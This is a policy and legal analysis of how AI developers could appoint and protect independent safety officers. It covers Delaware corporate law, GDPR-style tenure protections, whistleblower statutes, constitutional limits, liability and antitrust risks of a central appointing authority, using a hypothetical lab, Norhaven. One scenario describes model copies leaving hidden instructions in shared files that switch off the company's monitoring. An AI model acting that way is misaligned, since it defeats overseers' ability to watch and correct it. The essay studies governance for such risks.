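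In 2024 the same court considered a contract closer to what a central authority would need. An insurance company had promised not to hire, dismiss or set the pay of any senior manager without its founder's consent. The founder's son was chief executive, so the board could not replace him unless his father agreed. The judge, Travis Laster, held the promise invalid in *Opinion Addressing the Validity of Provisions in a Governance Agreement* (2024). The company had since allowed its independent directors to override the founder by a unanimous vote, but the promise still conflicted with Delaware's rules on officers. Laster noted that the company could have put the founder's rights in its charter.

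Delaware has since relaxed its rules on such contracts. Under a 2024 amendment to the Delaware Code, a company may promise current or prospective stockholders not to take certain actions without the consent of a named person or body. In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court also reversed a ruling against a similar founder's agreement at the investment bank Moelis. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) explains that the stockholder had sued too late, so the court did not decide whether the agreement was valid. *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into DExit Debate* (Rappaport, Lindemuth and Shapiro, 2026) reports that the court did treat the terms as voidable rather than void, which means they stand unless somebody challenges them in time.

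The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust both hold shares in the companies they oversee, so under the amendment either could probably sign a contract that forbids the company to dismiss its safety officer without the foundation's or the trust's consent. A central authority with no shares could not use the amendment. It could ask to buy one share in each developer, but a court might doubt that it was contracting as a stockholder. A developer that wanted to give an outside body this power would be safer putting that power in its charter.

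The officer's own employment contract offers less security. California, like most states, presumes that employment is at will, but a company can promise to keep an officer for three years unless they commit misconduct. If it breaks the promise, a court will normally award the officer money rather than reinstatement. Norhaven's chief executive could therefore remove her safety officer a week before a launch if the company was willing to pay damages.

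### Whose orders the officer follows

Officers already owe their company some duty to report bad news. In a lawsuit over sexual harassment at McDonald's, stockholders accused David Fairhurst, its former head of human resources, of failing to act on signs of a widespread problem. Fairhurst argued that only directors had a duty of oversight. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected that argument in January 2023.

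He held that officers must try in good faith to gather information about their own area, and must either deal with warning signs or report them to a superior. A finance chief is responsible for financial information, while a chief compliance officer probably has to watch the whole company. An officer who receives credible evidence of lawbreaking may not dismiss it as "not in my area".

Laster drew on an earlier case that is even closer to AI safety. The director of safety at the airline Tower Air allegedly told executives about faulty aircraft maintenance, and they did nothing. After the airline went bankrupt, a federal appeals court allowed a claim against the executives to proceed, writing, "Lives are on the line". A chief executive who ignores her safety officer therefore takes some personal legal risk.

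The risk is small because an officer breaches the duty of oversight only by acting in bad faith, not by making an honest misjudgment. The claim also belongs to the company, so the board usually decides whether to bring it. The McDonald's suit failed about five weeks after Laster's opinion, partly because the stockholders had not shown that they could bypass the board (Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023)). A hospital harmed by Norhaven's model could not sue under this duty, because officers owe it to their company and not to the public.

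The same duties create conflicts when an outside body gives the officer orders. Suppose a central authority tells Norhaven's safety officer to test the model for another two weeks, and not to tell the chief executive that the authority is also investigating her. She orders him to finish by Friday and asks what the authority wants. As the company's agent, he works under its control and must pass on facts it would want to know.

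The Delaware Courts opinion quotes an exception to that duty when sharing the facts would violate "a superior duty" to somebody else. Congress could create such a duty by statute. A private standards body probably could not create one alone, but Norhaven could agree in advance which of the body's orders the officer must follow and what he may keep from management. Without such a statute or agreement, he has to choose between disobeying the authority and giving his employer a reason to dismiss him.

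### Pay, shares and severance

A safety officer who owns company shares loses money when a release is late, as calculated in the last section. Norhaven could instead pay the officer entirely in cash. Someone who would have received $4 million in shares over four years could receive $1 million a year on fixed dates, whether or not Norhaven released anything. The officer would give up the chance of a large gain, so Norhaven might have to pay more than $1 million a year to attract a good candidate.

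If the officer holds unvested shares, the severance terms matter, because dismissal for cause can cost the officer a lot of money. In 2019 McDonald's board negotiated a separation agreement with its chief executive and dismissed him without cause. It dismissed David Fairhurst, its head of human resources, for cause, and he received neither severance nor that year's bonus. An AI developer's contract with its safety officer should state that an unwelcome finding is never cause for dismissal, and let an arbitrator decide disputed cases. Otherwise, a chief executive who wants to avoid paying could call the finding poor judgment and dismiss the officer for cause.

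Generous severance also has a drawback. If all $4 million of shares vested when Norhaven dismissed the officer without cause, he could collect four years' worth of shares in a month by being difficult enough to get dismissed. If half of them vested, he would have less reason to provoke a dismissal. But a 30% chance of losing the other $2 million would still be an expected loss of $600,000, so the contract would reduce the pressure on him but not remove it.

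The developer should fund the severance, since its own conduct makes the protection necessary. An independent trustee should hold the money from the officer's first day so that management cannot demand silence in return for payment. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit documents to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

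### Private employees whom European law protects

European law already gives some company employees much of the independence that a safety officer would need. Article 37 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires a company whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer, who checks that the company handles personal data lawfully. The company can choose one of its own employees or hire someone under a service contract.

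Article 38 forbids the company from telling the officer how to do this work, and from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing it. Management can still appoint the officer but loses much of its power to instruct or remove them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

Germany adds stronger protection for data protection officers. If the law requires an employer to have one, the employer may dismiss that officer only for a reason serious enough to justify ending the employment without notice. The protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the post. At Norhaven, a similar rule would stop the chief executive from letting the safety officer's term end in the spring and dismissing him in the summer.

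The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the German rule in *Leistritz* (2022). Leistritz, a German company, appointed its head of legal affairs as data protection officer in February 2018. Less than six months later it gave her notice, saying it was reorganising and would hire outside firms for both jobs. The German courts held that a reorganisation was not a good enough reason. Leistritz appealed, and Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the EU court whether a country may protect these officers more strictly than the GDPR does.

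The GDPR prevents a company from dismissing its data protection officer over the officer's work, and the EU court ruled that national law may also limit dismissals for unrelated reasons. But national law may not force a company to keep an officer who is no longer qualified or does not do the job properly. This seems a sensible limit for AI safety officers too. Some German legal scholars had objected that their country's rule puts economic pressure on companies to keep an officer for a long time, and a small developer might hesitate to fill a post that it could not easily close.

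A second German case concerned a data protection officer who had another role in the same company. In *Case C‑453/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such an officer has a conflict of interest if their other duties include deciding why and how the company processes personal data. By the same reasoning, nobody who decides which models to train should judge whether they are safe. That would count against combining the two jobs, as Anthropic did when its chief science officer became its Responsible Scaling Officer.

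Data protection officers are a weaker precedent for a safety officer with a veto. They advise, monitor and report, but the company makes the final decision and answers to the regulator if it breaks the law. A company may tolerate a data protection officer it cannot easily dismiss partly because that officer cannot stop a product.

Germany has different protections for its workplace-safety specialists, the engineers and technicians who advise employers on preventing accidents. If the workforce has elected a works council to represent it, the employer needs the council's consent to appoint or remove a specialist on its own staff, and a conciliation board can settle a disagreement. The specialist reports directly to the head of the site and takes no instructions on how to apply professional knowledge.

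Workers who could be hurt in an accident have a strong reason to choose a good safety officer. At an AI developer, the harm may fall on strangers, while a successful launch raises the value of the staff's own shares. Hundreds of OpenAI's employees have called for a slower industry, but most of the workforce sided with Sam Altman against the board in 2023. A staff vote might therefore protect a popular safety officer better than a strict one. American developers also have no works councils, and federal labour law restricts staff committees that an employer creates.

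### Retaliation and security of tenure

In the United States, legislators have concentrated on people who report a danger. California's SB 53 covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it covers safety officers. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. Ziosi describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and that requires insiders who are willing to speak.

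An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must first show that their report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have also covered people who report violations of the AI Act. The rules protect contractors as well as employees, so they could cover an embedded evaluator. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for other good reasons. The rules are less likely to help someone who works in San Francisco under an American contract.

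A company barred from retaliating can still dismiss someone for any other lawful reason, or for none. Suppose Norhaven's officer reports the failed test in March and loses his job in a reorganisation in June. Under California's law, he must link his dismissal to the report, and the company's lawyers can point out that 40 other people lost their jobs that day. Under a rule like Germany's, the company would need a serious reason to dismiss him in particular, however many others it dismissed.

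Security of tenure and protection against retaliation differ most for an officer who has not reported anything yet. A chief executive who expects trouble can replace a strict officer before the tests begin, when there is no report to retaliate against. Security of tenure would prevent this, but it would also protect an incompetent officer for longer, and it makes sense only for a few senior posts. For the hundreds of other people who work on safety at these companies, protection against retaliation is more practical.

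### What Congress could require

Congress could give American safety officers similar security. Federal law overrides Delaware's, and federal agencies have already required independent directors to control the removal of compliance officers at mutual funds and at Facebook. A law could require each large developer to appoint a safety officer, forbid dismissal except for cause and let a court order reinstatement. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that regulation should focus on the company rather than on particular models, because models change almost weekly. A rule about a senior post would fit that approach.

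An officer who exercised government power would raise a constitutional question, because the US Constitution prescribes how "Officers of the United States" are appointed. The president nominates the most important ones and the Senate confirms them, while Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint the rest. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that the rule covers anyone with "significant authority" under federal law, and added in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) that it applies only if the person also holds a continuing position.

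A safety officer with the power to fine Norhaven or issue legally binding orders to it would very likely meet that test. Neither Norhaven's board nor a private standards body could then appoint the officer. An officer who only advises management would not meet the test.

A veto that federal law requires is harder to classify. Public companies must have private auditors examine their accounts, and those auditors are not generally treated as federal officials. If Norhaven chose its own safety officer and he applied the company's framework, a legal requirement for his signature would resemble the audit requirement. If a federal body selected him and told him which standards to apply, his refusal to sign would look more like an act of government.

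One compromise comes from aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows some Boeing employees to certify on its behalf that parts of an aircraft meet its rules. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress passed a law in 2020 that requires the FAA to approve the individuals who do this work and forbids managers to interfere with them. The FAA can withdraw their authority at any time. These employees are the closest American precedent for a safety officer who is on a developer's payroll but exercises public power. The precedent is also a warning, since investigators found after the crashes that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of these employees.

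The Constitution also limits Congress's freedom to give public power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set binding rules on wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a new version, in which producers proposed prices and a government commission decided. In 2025 the Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme that a private company helps to run, because the Federal Communications Commission keeps control of the decisions.

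Lower courts have applied the same idea to FINRA, the private regulator of stockbrokers that Demis Hassabis took as his model. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the case. If Congress gave an AI standards body the power to impose safety officers on developers, a federal agency should therefore be able to review each choice before it took effect. These reviews would add some delay, but less than years of litigation over the whole scheme.

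A body whose members join voluntarily avoids much of this problem, because its power comes from their consent. Ball proposes private bodies that the government would license to certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The bodies could make an independent safety officer a condition of certification. A developer that disliked the condition could look for a more lenient body, or leave the scheme and lose the protection.

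The government also faces legal limits on putting its own staff in a company's offices. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had to compensate farms if it gave union organisers a right to enter their land. But the Court said that governments could generally still require health and safety inspections as a condition of a licence without paying. The Constitution also restricts searches of businesses without a warrant, with exceptions for a few closely regulated industries. Congress's safest legal course would therefore be to require developers to hold a licence and make access for a resident official one of its conditions, much as it does for nuclear plants.

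### Three legal forms

These rules leave three practical ways to employ the officer.

| | Company employee with protected tenure | Secondee from another organisation | Public official stationed inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The company, perhaps with a regulator's consent | The outside organisation, under an agreement with the company | A department head or the president |
| Who can end the posting | The company, for cause | Whoever the agreement names | The government |
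| Who pays | The company | The outside organisation, from fees or a levy | The government, perhaps from a levy |
| What it needs in law | A charter rule, or a statute for real security | The company's consent, or a statute with government review | A statute, and probably a licence for the company |

The protected employee requires the smallest change to the law and keeps the closest contact with the engineers. A secondee has a career elsewhere, but the arrangement depends on a carefully written agreement. If the agreement lets Norhaven send the secondee home at a week's notice, Norhaven can stop the safety review, even if the outside employer keeps paying the secondee. An official has the clearest right to give orders, but Norhaven's engineers may call a lawyer before answering the official's questions.

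### Who pays for a wrong decision

Suppose the officer approves Norhaven's model and criminals use it to do $100 billion of damage to hospitals. If the officer is an employee, the hospitals would sue Norhaven, which is generally responsible for what its staff do at work. They would have to trace the damage to Norhaven's model and also prove that the company was careless, and they could recover no more than its $20 billion. Under Ball's proposal, Norhaven might owe nothing, because the attackers misused its product.

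The officer is unlikely to pay much. The hospitals could sue him too, but he has little money compared with their losses. Norhaven could also sue him for breaching his duties. Since 2022, Delaware has let companies protect certain senior officers from stockholders' claims of carelessness, but not from claims by the company itself. A head of safety is not on the standard list of those officers, so his contract should provide for insurance and require the company to cover his legal costs.

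Delaware law gives directors better protection when the safety officer is the company's own employee. It protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts selected with reasonable care on the company's behalf. Directors who relied on a secondee from a central authority might not be protected, since the authority would have chosen the secondee for its own purposes. A statute could easily close this gap.

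If the authority seconded the officer, a court would ask who controlled the work that went wrong. The authority might share the liability if it set the tests and directed the officer. With a budget of $100 million a year, it could not pay even 1% of the damage. It would probably refuse to send anyone unless Norhaven agreed to cover such claims, and the hospitals would again depend on Norhaven's $20 billion.

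If the officer is a federal official, the hospitals generally cannot sue the official personally over decisions made on the job. They can sue the United States, but not over decisions that involve policy judgment. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied that exception to a fire that had killed most of the people on a Varig airliner, and held that the government was not liable for how the FAA had certified the aircraft. A claim against the government might succeed if the official had skipped a test the rules required. Otherwise the hospitals could still sue Norhaven, which would cite the official's approval as evidence of its own care.

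A wrong refusal is cheaper but can still cost Norhaven $300 million. The company could not expect to recover that from an employee for an honest mistake. If the officer were seconded from the authority, Norhaven could sue the authority if their agreement allowed it. A single successful claim would consume three years of the authority's budget, and that risk might make it reluctant to support a strict officer. If the officer were a federal official, Norhaven could ask a court to overturn the refusal but would probably receive no compensation for the month it had lost.

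## Can one authority direct officers at rival companies?

A central authority with officers at both Norhaven and its competitor would know which models each company had nearly ready, what was wrong with them and when the company hoped to launch them. Either company would pay to learn this about the other. The two could also use the authority to agree on release dates, prices or output, perhaps without ever meeting. The authority could leak trade secrets too, such as a training method that took one of them a year to develop.

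The earlier example of central appointment left out this problem. Norhaven's chief executive lost her argument for releasing the model because the competitor's model had failed the same test. She could have known that only if the authority had told her the competitor's confidential result. The authority could have achieved the same outcome by announcing in advance that every comparable model must pass the test before release. She could then have relied on the rule without learning the competitor's result.

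### When separate contracts become a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements between competitors to limit output are normally in this group, and that a joint promise to stop developing or releasing models closely resembles one.

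Norhaven may delay a model for as long as it likes, because a company that acts alone makes no agreement. Felstead contrasts this with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and the other developers hear about the failure and pause similar models. The legal risk is high if the developers formally promise one another to do this. It is lower if each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.

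A central authority whose officers can block releases would resemble that shared auditor. Felstead also points out that a plaintiff would prove an agreement existed by using the same features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for leaving.

Safety may not be a good defence either. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, but in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore advises companies that courts will view a plan to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a plan to slow down together.

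Rival companies that coordinate through a go-between are still subject to antitrust law. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through shared software, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The hotels allegedly knew that their rivals were also giving the software private price and occupancy data, and largely followed its recommendations. A year earlier another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) concludes that both rulings depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. A central authority would pool such information by design, so its legal position would depend heavily on what it passed back to the companies.

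### Shared officers and shared standards

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at once if the companies are above a certain size, even if that person never passes secrets between them. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 while the FTC, which also enforces competition law, was examining his two roles.

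Section 8 covers only officers whom a board elects or chooses. A safety officer shared by two developers would violate it if both boards appointed him, but perhaps not if he were an outside contractor. If Norhaven makes its safety officer an officer in the legal sense, the bylaws can protect him, but Section 8 also covers him.

Giving each developer a different officer removes most of the problem. But the Justice Department has argued that one organisation can break the rule by placing different people on the boards of rivals as its deputies. A plaintiff might use the same argument against a private authority with board-appointed officers at five developers. Courts have rarely tested this argument, and it would be much harder to use against a federal agency.

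| Design | Sherman Act | Clayton Act, Section 8 | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer shared by two developers | High risk, because one person knows both launch plans | Applies if both boards appoint the officer | Very hard to protect |
| Separate officers under one director | Depends on what the director passes on and whether orders affect launches | Possible for a private authority | Manageable if the teams stay apart |
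| A common standard with no common command | Lowest risk, if each company decides for itself | Does not apply | Little to leak |

Even a common standard can harm competition if rivals write it. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that competition laws could apply to what they did. Small developers should therefore be able to meet an AI standard, and people from outside the largest companies should help write it.

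Most of the risk comes from the powers to instruct officers and receive their reports. An authority could choose, pay and dismiss the officers at every developer without knowing any of their launch dates. But it would have to employ the officers itself, because competitors are not allowed to agree on what to pay safety staff or to promise not to hire each other's staff. In 2010 the Justice Department made Google, Apple and four other companies end agreements not to approach one another's employees.

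### What European law would ask

The European Union's main rule against cartels, Article 101 of its founding treaty, covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Mayer Brown reports that EU enforcers can therefore pursue companies for exchanging information without proving a formal agreement. A go-between can also be liable. In 2015 the EU's highest court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings for a cartel of chemical companies although it made no chemicals.

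Companies can defend their cooperation if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. A European regulator would probably ask whether the authority could have warned Norhaven's competitor, Eastmere, without revealing Norhaven's plans, which is usually possible.

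Europe also punishes agreements that slow technical improvement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. (Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.)

### A six-week delay

In February Norhaven's officer discovers a new hazard. When many copies of the model work on one task, some leave hidden instructions for the others in shared files, and these instructions can switch off the company's monitoring. Norhaven moves the launch from 3 March to 14 April to fix the problem. The authority learns everything the same day, and it also has an officer at Eastmere, which is training a similar model.

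| Information | Tell Eastmere? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard | Yes, at once, without Norhaven's name | Eastmere's model may have the same fault |
| The test that detects it | Yes, after removing details of how Norhaven trains its models | Eastmere needs the method, not Norhaven's score |
| The six-week delay | No, unless Norhaven has announced it | It reveals a competitor's output |
| The new launch date | No, unless Norhaven has announced it | Eastmere could plan its own launch and prices around it |

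In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that policy as a useful model for sharing weaknesses, incidents and defences. The policy is much less helpful on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which are closer to what companies compete on.

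Suppose Eastmere has 10 million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and it planned to cut the price to $15 when Norhaven's new model appeared. If it learns that the model has been delayed by six weeks, it can postpone the price cut and collect about $70 million more from its customers.

The authority would do better to require Eastmere to pass the new test than to tell it about Norhaven's delay. Eastmere may then have to delay its own launch too, but because of a fault in its model rather than its rival's timetable. There is a reasonable argument for telling Eastmere, since its engineers may be skipping tests because they think Norhaven will launch on 3 March, and they could slow down if they knew the truth. But they might equally speed up to exploit the gap. And if the authority told each company about the other's delays so that both could relax, it would be helping them to coordinate, however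 good its motives.

Even if the authority follows the table, Eastmere may guess where the warning came from, since there are so few leading developers. Guessing will be easier if Norhaven's launch does not happen. The authority can make it harder by issuing warnings in a standard form to all developers, including the one that found the hazard. It should not hold back an urgent warning to protect Norhaven's anonymity.

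### What nuclear operators tell one another

American nuclear operators share safety information through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every operator of a US nuclear power plant has joined. INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes so that other plants can avoid repeating them.

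INPO keeps its grades confidential, which encourages staff to admit mistakes, but it can still put pressure on a poor performer. Its president discusses the results with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a weak plant is embarrassed in front of the people whose opinions they value most. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

INPO's pressure can work slowly. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before federal regulators learned that operators had slept on duty and shut the plant in 1987. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left within months. Another drawback is that INPO keeps its grades secret, even from people who live near a plant. INPO's reviewers, like the government's inspectors, also missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

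The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a good precedent for sharing information about hazards, but a weaker one for central appointment. Plant owners still choose their own safety managers, and a government regulator, not INPO, can order a shutdown. In INPO's early years, most of its members were local monopolies that did not compete for customers. They shared a strong interest in safety because another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants.

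Airlines are a closer match because they do compete. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, cited them as a precedent. Since 2007 US airlines have pooled flight data and pilots' reports in a programme that MITRE, a nonprofit, runs with the aviation regulator. An airline can compare its own record with the industry's but cannot look up a named rival's.

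### Keeping the companies' information apart

Averaging would hide an AI developer's results less well than it hides an airline's. Suppose the authority tells two developers, Norhaven and Eastmere, that their models failed to resist an average of 6.5% of attacks. Norhaven knows its own figure was 6%, so it can work out that Eastmere's was 7%.

Until 2023, the US competition agencies had a rule of thumb for hospitals that shared data on prices and costs. They would not normally object if a third party collected the data, the data were at least three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter. The few leading AI developers might not meet the last two conditions. Waiting three months would be fine for statistics about delayed launches, but far too slow for a warning.

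The authority's best protection is therefore to limit who knows what. Officers at Norhaven and Eastmere would belong to separate teams that do not share files or discuss launches. A small hazard desk at headquarters would receive reports from both teams, with names and dates removed, and look for patterns. Companies planning a merger use a similar arrangement, in which an isolated "clean team" studies both firms' secret figures and gives managers only a summary. The director would still need some results with names attached to judge an officer's work, but could see them after the launch.

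These barriers make the authority less useful, because people may miss a connection between two odd findings if nobody is allowed to compare full reports. Members of the hazard desk should probably see more detail when they ask for it, keep a record of what they saw and accept a longer wait before joining a developer. If they worked for the federal government, leaking a trade secret would also be a crime.

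Government supervision also helps with competition law, but only if officials actually oversee the authority's decisions. North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, told businesses not run by dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board could not claim the state's immunity from competition law, because no state official had actively supervised its decision. An AI authority run by developers could face the same problem if officials only approved its budget once a year.

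Congress can also write an exemption. In 2015 it allowed companies to exchange cyber threat information without breaching the competition laws, originally for ten years. The Defense Production Act is another possible route, since it lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors to meet a threat to national defence, and gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defence against competition lawsuits. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves developers more room than the argument over a waiver suggests.

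Other protections are only partial. A law on joint research can limit damages and requires courts to consider a project's benefits, but Holland & Knight warns that it does not fully cover a slowdown. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might seek similar treatment as a standards body, but that treatment does not extend to the companies that take part.

### The companies ask for a waiver

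The US competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reported in the summer of 2026 that they had not replaced them. In April that year, the Justice Department's acting competition chief said his team was watching how AI companies shared information (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

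When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, he asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Sam Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

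The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's competition division, was more open. Perfil reports that he said the administration might update the 2014 policy for AI and offered to meet any developer with a concern, but that none had asked by 17 September.

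*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Congress had still not finished the bill in late November. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) summarises the negotiations and mentions chip exports but not the exemption.

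Felstead argues that competition law discourages companies from cooperating on safety, even if a court would eventually allow it, because they could face years in court and triple damages if they lose. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even when federal officials decide not to. Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name for Musk's xAI), relying on the companies' own public statements, including the request for a waiver (Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

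The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own. They want a court to forbid joint limits on the pace of development, computing power or release dates, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). A complaint is only an accusation, and public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a binding deal. Still, Felstead thinks lawsuits of this kind make companies wary of cooperating.

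*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Past cases make that suspicion reasonable. In the steel-conduit case, companies used a safety code to exclude a rival product, and in the diesel case, companies cooperated to hold back cleaner engines. The largest AI developers would also gain from rules that newcomers could not afford to meet. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under a waiver.

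Both sides can be right because they are mostly discussing different activities. Mondaq reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's competition division, thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law already allows it. His argument is convincing for work on hazards and tests, but not for a joint slowdown. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts who replied opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

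An authority that only shared tests and information about hazards could ask for such a letter before placing any officers. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs, though it might influence a judge. If the authority's officers could also stop releases at several companies, it would need something stronger. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold, because developers would not be conspiring by obeying it.

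A bill Anthropic drafted in October would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would not require Norhaven and Eastmere to agree on anything. But it would prohibit every other federal body from suspending a model, so a separate federal authority could not give its officers a veto. Norhaven's unrepaired model has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage, and the judge would have to decide whether that risk was imminent.

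## Who controls the central appointer?

A central authority that complies with competition law could still fail, because somebody has to choose its director and can usually dismiss them. Central appointment makes safety officers depend on one organisation instead of five chief executives, so whoever controls that organisation can weaken the safety checks at every developer at once.

Suppose a new government replaces the authority's director, and within two days the new director raises the maximum permitted share of successful attacks on a model from 1% to 10%. Norhaven's model, at 6%, and Eastmere's, at 7%, now pass. Neither chief executive has pressured anyone. All five safety officers still have their jobs, but any who object can expect to be transferred.

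A captured authority could also be too strict with one company. If the government disliked Norhaven, the director could keep ordering extra tests there while approving Eastmere's model in a week.

### One body or five companies

A central appointer can make it more likely that all safety officers are ineffective at once, even if it is more reliable than any single chief executive. Suppose each of five chief executives has a 30% chance in any year of making their safety officer ineffective, while a central authority has a 10% chance of losing its independence and making all five ineffective. If the chief executives act separately, the chance that all five officers are ineffective in the same year is about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 10 under the authority.

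But the chance that at least one officer is ineffective is 83% when five chief executives make the appointments, and still only 10% with the authority. If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, the authority is much safer on these figures. The 1 in 400 estimate is also too low, since a race to release models puts pressure on all the chief executives at once. On the other hand, one weak officer is easy to notice beside four strong ones. If a central authority fails, there are no strong officers for comparison, so the failure may last longer.

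The case for a central appointer assumes that capturing a public authority is harder than tempting a chief executive. Supporters can argue that one public body is easier to watch than several private ones, because its budget is published and Congress can call its director to testify. Reporters and researchers can concentrate on one office instead of five companies that keep their safety decisions secret. But lobbyists also have only one office to persuade, and if the authority loses its independence, people may notice and still be unable to restore it.

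### The inspectors general

President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in January 2025, citing "changing priorities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. In his first term, he had removed inspectors with little explanation beyond a loss of confidence. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring by law 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", as Law&Crime reports.

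Congress received neither the 30 days' notice nor the reasons that the law requires. The inspectors general got a two-sentence email, and their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. Government Executive (2025) reports that she did not think missing the notice period did them irreparable harm, because the president could lawfully remove them again after giving Congress notice and his reasons. By the time of the ruling, he had nominated successors at four of the eight agencies.

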